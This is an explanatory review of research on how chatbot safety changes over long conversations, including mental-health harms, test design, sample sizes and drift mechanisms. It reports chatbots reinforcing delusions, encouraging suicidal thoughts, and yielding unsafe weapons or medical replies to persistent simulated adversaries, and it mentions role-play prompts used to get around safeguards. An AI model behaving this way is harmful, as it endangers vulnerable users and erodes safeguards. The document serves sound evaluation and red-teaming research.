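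People can also score high for different reasons. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* warns that people who use chatbots intensively to work faster may score similarly to people who use them to cope with loneliness. Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users had light to moderate dependence. They caution that nobody has checked such scales against clinical assessments and that researchers risk treating ordinary or even helpful use as an illness. Until someone does that check, these scales are more useful for comparing groups than for deciding who has come to harm.

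### When only a few users are at risk

The same exposure can have different effects in different groups, which epidemiologists call effect modification. Peanuts, for example, are harmless to most people but dangerous to a few. If chatbots work the same way, a curve of the average user's harm against conversation length could look flat while some users come to serious harm.

Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable, and heavy use raises their risk of some harm from 0.1% to 20%. Everyone else's risk stays at 0.1% however much they use the chatbot.

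| Group | Share of users | Risk with light use | Risk with heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All users | 100% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The average risk with heavy use is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. On a graph scaled to show the vulnerable group's risk, the line for all users would look almost flat. Yet among 100,000 heavy users there would be about 300 cases instead of 100, and the vulnerable 1% would account for 200 of them.

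A study would need about 7,900 light users and 7,900 heavy users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the average. If all the participants were vulnerable, about 40 in each group would be enough. But no ethics committee should let researchers assign people to heavy use that is expected to harm one in five of them. Researchers could instead observe vulnerable people's existing use or help some of them cut down.

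An average curve can also be flat because benefits cancel out harms. If heavy use made 20% of people two points lonelier and the other 80% half a point less lonely, the average would not change.

Researchers can start with clinical records to find out which groups to study separately. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the notes of patients with psychotic disorders at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for mentions of AI, and identified patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of these cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis.

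That makes first-episode patients an obvious group to study, but it doesn't measure their risk. Their rate would be about 14 times that of the other patients if they made up 10% of all the centre's patients with psychosis, but the same if they made up 61%. The notes also miss any chatbot use that patients did not mention or clinicians did not record.

Vulnerable people might be more sensitive to the same replies, or they might receive worse ones. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, chatbots behaved worse with simulated users who had a mental health vulnerability than with healthy ones. Sehgal and colleagues found no robust sign that ChatGPT was more sycophantic towards real users with more depressive symptoms, after accounting for topic and other differences. Researchers can't distinguish between these two possibilities by measuring only hours of use, so they need to record the replies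 as well.

### Sample sizes for rare harms

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement also estimated that, in a given week, around 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Diel and colleagues point out that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users is more than a million people.

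These figures describe what people wrote, and many of those people would have been unwell even if they had never used ChatGPT. The figures are still useful for planning a study. The table gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups, such as light and heavy users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a higher weekly rate in one group.

| Sign | Weekly rate | Expected cases among 1,000 users | Per group, to detect a doubling | Per group, to detect a 25% rise |
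|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.7 | 34,000 | 400,000 |
| Suicidal planning, or heightened attachment | 0.15% | 1.5 | 16,000 | 190,000 |

A week-long study of 1,000 typical users would have about a 50% chance of including nobody with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Finding no such cases would therefore be very weak evidence of safety.

The table assumes that researchers classify every user correctly, which is unrealistic for rare conditions. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. If 700 of a million users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users would flag about 1,630 people, only 630 of them correctly. If heavy use doubled the number of real cases, the number of people flagged would rise by only 39%. The study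 would then need far more people than the table shows, or clinicians to check the flagged conversations.

Health records offer larger samples. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a Danish team that searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The team found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, or about one in 1,400. The true number could be higher, because clinicians may not have asked about chatbots.

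Researchers need fewer participants if they recruit people at highest risk, or if they start with people who have already been harmed and review their earlier chat logs. They can also measure a more common problem that may precede a crisis, such as lost sleep before a manic episode, but they would need to show that sleep lost to chatbot use predicts mania.

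## Measuring how a chatbot's replies change turn by turn

To test a chatbot turn by turn, researchers write profiles of the users they want to represent and have the chatbot talk with a simulated user based on each profile. They grade every reply and plot the share that fails at each turn, then repeat the conversations to see how much the results vary. Their choices at each step can change the shape of the curve.

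### Running the test

The simulated users' profiles determine whose conversations the test represents. In their SIM-VAIL framework, Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 profiles by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky plan. They gave the healthy simulated users in the comparison group the same six aims.

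Researchers also have to decide how hard the simulated user pushes. Spiral-Bench, a public test by the independent researcher Sam Paech, measures how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial ideas over 20 turns. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted it to study ChatGPT. They told the model playing the user to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to initiate it. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to provoke a safety failure. If a simulated user pushes harder with every turn, the failure rate can rise even though the chatbot would have responded just as badly to the same message at turn 1.

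Simulated users sometimes do things that no person would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting while reporting an ambulance ride and arrival at the hospital, when a real person would probably have stopped typing. ChatGPT responded positively throughout.

Some tests instead have the model continue an existing conversation. OpenAI has tested models on very long conversations whose earlier turns contain bad replies from its past models, and Anthropic has tested whether Claude could correct course in real conversations that had already taken a worrying direction. This method is good for comparing models because they all receive the same conversation. But it measures how well a model recovers from mistakes already in the transcript, and cannot show how soon the model would have made its own.

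Grading can be as simple as labelling each reply safe or unsafe. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants check every reply for eight behaviours, four good (such as pushing back) and four bad (such as reinforcing a delusion), and rate the strength of each from 1 to 3. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model score replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

Grades for single replies are noisy. The correlation between the grades given by Kirgis and colleagues' two assistants was 0.41 across the eight behaviours. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the correlation was also 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply, and 0.49 between a clinician and the language model. Random errors of this size largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of conversations, but they make it risky to name the exact turn at which a particular conversation went wrong.

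To draw the curve, researchers calculate a failure rate for each turn:

failure rate at turn t = unsafe replies at turn t ÷ conversations that reached turn t

The failure rate at each turn depends on whether the test continues after a chatbot fails. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations fail at turn 5 and would keep failing if continued, while the other 70 remain safe. If the test continues, the failure rate at turn 6 is 30%. If the test stops each conversation at its first failure, only the 70 safe ones reach turn 6, and the rate there is zero. Weilnhammer and colleagues ended a conversation when the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns, and the median conversation lasted eight. Their later turns therefore leave out many of the conversations that failed early. Stopping at the first failure is reasonable for estimating when failures begin, but that requires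 a different curve.

### How many conversations to run

The same profile can lead to a safe conversation in one run and a dangerous one in another, so researchers repeat each conversation with different seeds, the numbers that determine a chatbot's random word choices.

A test with no failures at all still leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is

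(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. After 100 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a million conversations like those in the test would produce about 30,000 failures.

| Conversations with no failures | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 50 | up to 6% |
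| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

The rule applies to conversations rather than replies, because each reply depends on the ones before it. The 50 replies in a 50-turn conversation therefore don't count as 50 separate trials. To say that failures at turn 50 are rarer than 3%, researchers need 100 conversations that reach turn 50 and have no failure at that turn.

Researchers also learn less from repeating one profile than from adding new ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every profile three times with every chatbot. About 75% of the variation in their overall scores came from differences between the pairings of profile and chatbot, and the other 25% came from differences between runs of the same pairing. Running one profile a thousand times would therefore give a precise failure rate for that profile, but researchers would still have to test other profiles to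 learn their failure rates.

### How fast replies get worse

Salmani and Lewis ran much longer conversations for *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each model received two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate program, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe, and the conversations continued after the first unsafe reply.

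The researchers measured length by "depth", the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth reply, and depth 101 is the 51st. The table shows the share of replies that were safe, with depths converted to turns.

| Model and request | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
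| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for turn 6 come from an experiment that followed every branch of a conversation, with two alternative messages at each step and ten seeds. The figures for turn 51 come from 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

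In every row, at least two-thirds of the total decline in the safe share had happened by turn 6. The share fell by 8 to 11 percentage points per turn over the five turns after the opening reply, then by about half a point per turn or less over the next 45. Having fewer safe replies left to lose only partly explains the slowdown, since GPT-OSS-20B lost about half of its safe medical replies in those five turns but only 39% of the remainder in the next 45.

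In these conversations, replies worsened far more over the early turns than the later ones, so the turns were not equal doses. If they had been, 50 turns would have been about ten times as bad as five. A test of six to ten turns would have caught most of the problem, but not all of it, because replies were still getting worse between turns 6 and 51.

The turn-1 figures in the branching experiment are less certain than they look because each rests on only 20 replies, two from each seed. At 95% confidence, 20 safe replies out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The true decline could therefore be somewhat smaller than measured, but this uncertainty could not explain a fall to 61% or lower by turn 6.

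The simulated user pursued a harmful aim in every conversation, so the results apply to a persistent adversary. The study used only two requests and can't show how common the decline is across other subjects. All of its safety labels come from one automated classifier.

Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the decline to length alone. As a conversation grows, the user's repeated requests and the model's earlier concessions also accumulate. They found that the user's messages generally became safer, according to the Llama Guard classifier, while the replies kept getting worse, so increasingly blatant requests can't fully explain the decline. But a message that looks harmless by itself can still serve a harmful aim, so the classifier may have underestimated the pressure on the model. Separating these causes requires experiments that change the length while holding the content constant.

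Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' replies became more concerning as the turns went by, in much shorter conversations and without direct requests for instructions on self-harm, violence or crime. Across their 810 conversations, the rise in risk was steepest for simulated users with mania or psychosis. It also came earlier and was sharper when users wanted the chatbot to become someone they could depend on or to glorify their state of mind.

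Many of the replies seem supportive when read in isolation. The researchers argue that the danger comes from how such support interacts with a user's particular vulnerability. Validation may comfort someone after a bad day at work, but it can strengthen the delusions of a person with psychosis. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the study can't show how often this happens in practice, and the University of Oxford cautions against reading the results as estimates for ordinary use.

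### Models that start alike and end far apart

Not every model becomes less safe when a user persists. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) put 466 risky medical questions to two chatbots and had the same model play a persistent user in both sets of conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Chatbot | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
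| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

At turn 1, the difference between the two chatbots was small enough to be due to chance. By turn 4, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as the other chatbot. In a test of single replies, the two would have looked about equally safe.

GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate more than doubled in a single turn and then stayed level, while Claude's fell throughout. The simulated user adapted to each chatbot's replies, so the two chatbots received different messages after the first. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra turns weaken every model's safeguards.

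Weilnhammer and colleagues used a statistical method to sort their conversations into four groups by how risk changed over time. Risk stayed low in one group, rose gradually in another, rose soon after the first turn and stayed high in a third, and rose and then fell in the fourth. An average over all four would show a steady rise that many of the conversations didn't follow.

The researchers also took the first reply to score at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning than in a matching conversation with the original reply, and the benefit showed no clear sign of fading. Two conversations of the same length can therefore carry different risks because of one earlier reply.

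Two models can also have similar averages but behave differently over the course of a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT referred the simulated user to outside help, such as a doctor or a crisis line. Weighted by strength, the average was 0.81 per turn with GPT-4o and 0.85 with GPT-5. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, whereas GPT-5's started low and increased until near the end. If a user's delusions deepen over 20 turns, GPT-5's pattern is the better one, because the help comes when the user needs it most. (Each average comes from only 14 conversations, so the close match between them may be partly luck.)

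According to one research assistant's notes, GPT-4o spent the first five turns of a conversation calming the user and recommending professional help, then suddenly began to escalate after about turn 7. Across all the ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half. Someone running only a five-turn test might have concluded that GPT-5 was no improvement over GPT-4o.

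Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that newer chatbots generally behaved better than older ones from the same four companies, except for xAI's Grok. Of the nine chatbots tested, Grok 4 had the worst average score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best, at 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, and GPT-5 had the second best, at 3.02.

Claude models had also simulated the users and graded the replies, which might have favoured another Claude model. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both roles instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. That is still better than GPT-5's 3.02, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers did not retest the other eight chatbots this way. The study's senior author works for Microsoft, whose chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

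### The app, the API and the date of the test

Most researchers test chatbots through an API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. The public usually uses an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, called a system prompt, as well as filters and other safeguards. Weilnhammer and colleagues used APIs, so their results describe the underlying models rather than the finished products.

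To check how much this matters, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The figures below are averages per turn, weighted by strength, so a single reply can count several times.

| Model and route | Bad behaviours | Good behaviours |
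|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, but with 14 conversations in each row, that difference could be due to chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that an API test always overstates the risk, or correct its results by a fixed amount.

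The gap also depended on conversation length. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated far more through the API than in ChatGPT. After turn 15 of a 20-turn conversation, there was little difference between the two, so the protection that ChatGPT seemed to offer at the start had largely gone.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Spiral-Bench tested GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's release, and recorded about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on the 14 openings it shared with the study by Kirgis and colleagues. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, using the same API endpoint, or address, with the same name, good behaviour far outweighed bad.

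An update probably explains the reversal. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to improve its responses to people in distress. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93% on a difficult set of mental health conversations, and from 51% to 98% on conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI published these figures on 27 October.

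A model update during a test could look like drift. Testers can avoid this by using a fixed version where the company offers one, and by recording the date of every conversation. Chat logs from real users are harder to interpret because a conversation that lasts weeks, as Allan Brooks's did, may include replies from more than one version of the model, and the transcript alone won't show when the version changed.

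### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about long conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 figure of over 95% reliability in longer conversations came from a new test, which the company built from real-world scenarios that models were likely to fail. The company also said that when users asked for suicide or self-harm instructions, the updated GPT-5 was safer than before and its safety held up better as conversations went on.

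This is evidence of improvement, but the text of the announcement doesn't specify how many turns counted as long, or whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If 95% of 50-turn conversations contained no failures, one in 20 would contain at least one. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only 8% of 50-turn conversations would be free of failures. In practice, failures tend to cluster, so that share would be higher than 8%, but still far below 95%. The addendum that OpenAI published on the same day doesn't include the result.

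OpenAI later began testing models with simulated users who respond to what the chatbot writes. For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company graded every reply in "extended conversations" and found that 99.9% complied with its policies in conversations about mental health, 96.3% in those about emotional reliance and 91.3% in those about self-harm. Grading every reply is more informative than grading only the last one, but an average over all replies can't show drift. In a conversation of 23 turns, two bad replies would give a score of 91.3% whether they came at the beginning or the end.

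OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which a user's harmful intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains for the model. In such a test, a safe chatbot has to become more cautious as evidence of that intent builds up. A chatbot that behaves the same way throughout could fail, because a reply that was fine at turn 2 may not be fine at turn 12.

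Anthropic grades each conversation as a whole, and it passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Simulated users follow instructions from the company's policy experts and try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for the model both when accessed through the API without a system prompt and when used in the company's chat app.

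| Subject | Single replies, API | Whole conversations, API | Single replies, app | Whole conversations, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% | 100% | 88% |

A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so the fall from 99.3% to 60% doesn't necessarily mean severe drift. If 95% of its replies were appropriate at every turn, with no drift, about 60% of ten-turn conversations would pass.

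But the single-reply score was 99.3%, not 95%. At that rate, 93% of ten-turn conversations would pass, and it would take more than 70 turns for the pass rate to fall to 60%. In its account of the tests, Anthropic doesn't say how long the conversations were. Unless they were very long, something else must have lowered the score. It could be drift, harder problems from the simulated users, or stricter grading, since the two tests use different standards. Scores for each turn would help settle this.

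Anthropic's reviewers saw signs of drift when they read the transcripts. The model sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn", and Anthropic lists the model's ability to sustain a judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement. The company adds that these patterns were not pervasive and that the app's system prompt partly corrected them. The prompt raised the pass rate on the self-harm test from 60% to 94%.

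It is difficult to tell whether Claude models are getting better at handling multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, because Anthropic updates its tests between releases and the scores may not be comparable. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 4.5, at 60%.

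These tests are also small. The 60% score has a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, about what 50 conversations would give. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 100% on the same self-harm test in the app. If that score also came from about 50 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

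## Separating the effect of length from the effect of content

By turn 50, a user has usually revealed more, pushed harder and received more concessions than at turn 1, so a decline like the one Salmani and Lewis found may not be due to length. Researchers have to vary length separately from content to learn how much length contributes.

Most tests don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) expanded 18 reported cases in which chatbots contributed to severe harm, such as suicide or psychosis, into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, following a clinical model of how the condition progresses, with three to five messages per stage. Four models replied to these messages, producing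 157,054 turns, or about 18 per conversation. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply improved the user's situation, worsened it or made no difference. The table shows the share of replies that improved it.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 (homicide only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 87% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 54% | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 44% | 46% | 49% | 22% |
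| Euryale (a role-play model) | 26% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 7% |

Up to stage 4, replies from three of the models improved as the conversations went on, the opposite of what Salmani and Lewis found. The replies probably improved because the crisis became easier to recognise. In one scenario, a child begins by chatting about her puppy and ends by threatening to smash her iPad unless the chatbot comes back. If length was also weakening the models' safeguards, the clearer signs of distress could have hidden that effect.

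The drop at stage 5 is just as hard to interpret. Only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage, and models handled homicide badly overall. Excluding neutral replies, 45% of replies about homicide were helpful, compared with 77% of those about depression. The turn number, the severity and the mix of subjects all change at once. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' design is suited to their aim of finding where models fail, but it can't show whether length causes the failures.

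### A crossed experiment

Researchers can separate the two by sending a chatbot exactly the same message after different histories. The message might be "I've decided to stop taking my medication. Should I tell anyone?" A crossed experiment combines every length with every kind of content:

1. Write a test message that makes sense after any conversation, and keep its wording fixed.
2. Prepare histories of several lengths, such as 5, 20 and 50 turns, and include a condition with no history.
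3. At each length, prepare neutral, warm, distressed and delusional histories. Keep the intensity constant within each one, because if the distress deepens with every turn, severity again rises with length.
4. Match the histories' token counts at each length. Otherwise, 20 distressed turns might contain twice as much text as 20 neutral ones.
5. Let the model write its own replies to the user's scripted messages. Then make a copy of each history in which safe replies of similar length replace the model's own.
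6. Send the test message, grade the reply and end the conversation.

If failures rise between 5 and 50 neutral turns, length has an effect of its own. If they rise only after delusional histories, the number of turns matters because of what the turns contain. To separate the effect of turns from the effect of tokens, researchers can add histories with the same amount of text in fewer turns, for example by having the user paste in a long document.

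A delusional remark just before the test message might also have a strong effect regardless of the 49 turns before it. Researchers can check this by inserting the same two neutral turns before the test message in some conversations. If the difference between histories disappears, the model was responding mainly to the latest remarks.

The first grader should see only the test message and the reply, because a grader who has read a delusional history may judge an ambiguous reply more harshly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues hid the history from their grader for a similar reason. A second grader should read the whole conversation, because some replies are dangerous only in context, such as "Trust your instincts" said to someone who has spent 50 turns saying that her pills are poisoned.

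### How many conversations the experiment needs

Each combination of length, content and type of reply is a cell. To compare two cells with failure rates p₁ and p₂, researchers need roughly

conversations per cell = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. For failure rates of 2% and 5%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009, or about 585 conversations per cell. Distinguishing 2% from 10% takes about 135 conversations per cell, and 2% from 3% takes about 3,800.

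Combining three lengths, four kinds of content and two types of reply gives 24 conditions, and the condition with no history brings the total to 25. With 585 conversations per condition, the experiment needs 14,625 conversations. Researchers grade only one reply per conversation, so the experiment takes about a tenth as much grading as the clinical-stage study.

Researchers need a larger sample to show that length matters more in one kind of conversation than in another. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 5% with length in delusional conversations but stays at 2% in neutral ones, detecting the difference takes about 930 conversations per cell.

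The conversations in a cell also need different histories. If researchers draw ten replies from each history, and results from the same history have a correlation of 0.3, they need 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many replies as they would with one reply per history, or about 2,200 replies from 220 histories. This may still take less computation, because writing a 50-turn history takes far more than drawing another reply from it.

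### Possible causes of drift

The crossed experiment can also help explain why drift happens. One proposed cause is that early instructions become diluted as the conversation grows. A 1,000-token system prompt makes up half of the text after 1,000 tokens of conversation, but only 1% after 99,000. If dilution weakens the prompt's influence, failures should rise even in neutral conversations, and repeating the instructions just before the test message should reduce them.

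Models may also imitate their own earlier replies. After 40 flattering replies, a 41st is a plausible continuation of the text. If so, replacing the earlier replies with safe ones should remove most of the decline. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that replacing one concerning reply made later replies safer, which fits this explanation. But their simulated user could react to the safer reply, so the user's later messages may have changed too. The crossed experiment avoids this problem by keeping the user's messages the same.

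The user's claims also accumulate. A user who writes about poisoned pills for 30 turns fills the conversation with text that assumes the pills are poisoned. If this accumulation causes drift, the chatbot should fail more often after long delusional histories, even when all its earlier replies were safe.

Finally, a model may move away from the helpful assistant persona it was trained to have. Emotional conversations might encourage this even if the user makes no false claims, so warm conversation histories are a useful comparison.

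| Proposed cause | Long neutral history | Long warm history | Long delusional history | Delusional history with safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution of instructions | More failures | More failures | More failures | More failures |
| Imitation of earlier replies | No change | More failures if the replies were flattering | More failures if the replies were unsafe | Little change |
| Accumulated user claims | No change | No change | More failures | More failures |
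| Movement away from the assistant persona | Little change | More failures | More failures | Possibly a smaller rise |

Several causes may act at once. For instance, if safe replies removed half of the rise after delusional histories, imitation might explain part of the rise and the user's claims the rest.

Real conversations provide some evidence on these causes. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the logs that Moore and colleagues had collected, and tested what predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable. It reports the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship.

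| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.7 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| Undesirable content in the user's previous message | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Length had no detectable effect once the analysis accounted for the other predictors, which counts against dilution as the main cause in these conversations. Long conversations may still be less safe than short ones. If undesirable replies lead to more undesirable replies, the problem can grow with every turn, but that growth would appear in this analysis as an effect of earlier content rather than of length.

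The link with earlier content may not be causal either. A conversation about a delusion is likely to contain undesirable replies throughout, whether or not the early ones cause the later ones. Johnson and Huo argue that if a persistent topic explained the link, the user's previous message would predict undesirable replies as well as all the earlier content does. That seems doubtful, because an average over many messages usually reveals the topic more reliably than one message does. The results may also not apply to other people, because all 19 users had reported harm.

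### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it generates text. They asked three open-weight models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a demon. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for its ordinary replies. The result is a direction that they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

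The researchers then had simulated users talk to each model for up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI, with 100 conversations on each subject. The models stayed close to their usual persona in the coding and writing conversations but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All four subjects had the same 15-turn limit, so length alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

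The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, but note that this message depends on the earlier conversation.

The crossed experiment can miss drift if a model responds mainly to the latest message. A calm question about medication could return the model to its usual persona even after 50 distressed turns, although a real user would have continued to experience the drift. Researchers can guard against this by adding a second test message in the same tone as the history, but they should compare its results only between histories in that tone.

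Movement along the axis doesn't always lead to harm. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a character and then sent it a harmful request. The further the model was from its assistant persona in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful reply in the second, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The model was about equally far from that persona when playing angels and demons, but it gave more harmful replies as demons.

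The researchers also tested activation capping, which aims to prevent this movement by stopping activations from going beyond a set point on the axis. On prompts that used role-play to get around safeguards, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four ability tests. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from its usual persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

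Running the crossed experiment with and without capping would test more directly whether persona drift causes failures. If capping kept failures at 2% after both short and long distressed histories, that would be strong evidence that drift causes them. Outside researchers can run this test only on models whose activations they can access, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

### A formula for tipping points

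Johnson and Huo have also tried to predict when a conversation will go wrong. They set out a formula in February 2026 in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. Their paper in the journal *Patterns* that October received wide coverage, including Townsend's *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (2026) for SecurityWeek.

Their theory starts with attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. They represent each piece of a conversation as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. B is the average vector for desirable output and D for undesirable output. The dot product of two vectors, such as B·D, measures how strongly they align. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1, the number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one is

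n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) × exp(Pᵢ·B) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) × exp(B·B)]

Each Pᵢ is one piece of the conversation so far, and Σ adds up the results for all the pieces. Researchers round n* up to a whole number and treat a negative result as zero. The formula applies when B·D is greater than B·B, so that each desirable output brings the model closer to an undesirable one. If B·D is smaller, the output can remain desirable indefinitely.

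Johnson and Huo illustrate this with the vectors (0.4, −0.3) for a neutral question, (0.8, 0) for desirable output and (0.9, 0.5) for undesirable output. The formula's denominator is then 0.15, and each neutral question adds 0.15 to the numerator. A remark that leans towards the undesirable output, (0.2, 0.2), subtracts 0.14 from the numerator, while one that leans away from it, (−0.2, −0.2), adds 0.10.

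| History | Calculation | Desirable outputs before tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions and two remarks that lean towards undesirable output | (0.30 − 0.28) ÷ 0.15 = 0.1 | 1 |
| Two questions and two remarks that lean away from it | (0.30 + 0.20) ÷ 0.15 = 3.3 | 4 |

Both histories have four pieces, but one tips after a single desirable output and the other after four. The formula has no separate term for length. A remark that aligns equally with desirable and undesirable output contributes nothing, no matter how often the user repeats it.

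The order of messages can matter too. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) describes an experiment in which Johnson and Huo asked the same AI models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. In one order every answer was undesirable, and in the other every answer was acceptable. The sum in the formula doesn't depend on order, but the order of the questions can change the model's early answers, which become part of the history. A crossed experiment could include order as a factor by presenting the same turns in a different sequence.

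The evidence for the formula comes mostly from small, old models. *Competition for attention* tested six models, including GPT-2, each with at most 410 million parameters. The formula correctly predicted whether an undesirable answer would come immediately or later in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two that were too close to call. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13 of all 18 cases. Johnson and Huo later added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 18 correct predictions out of 19, again excluding two borderline cases.

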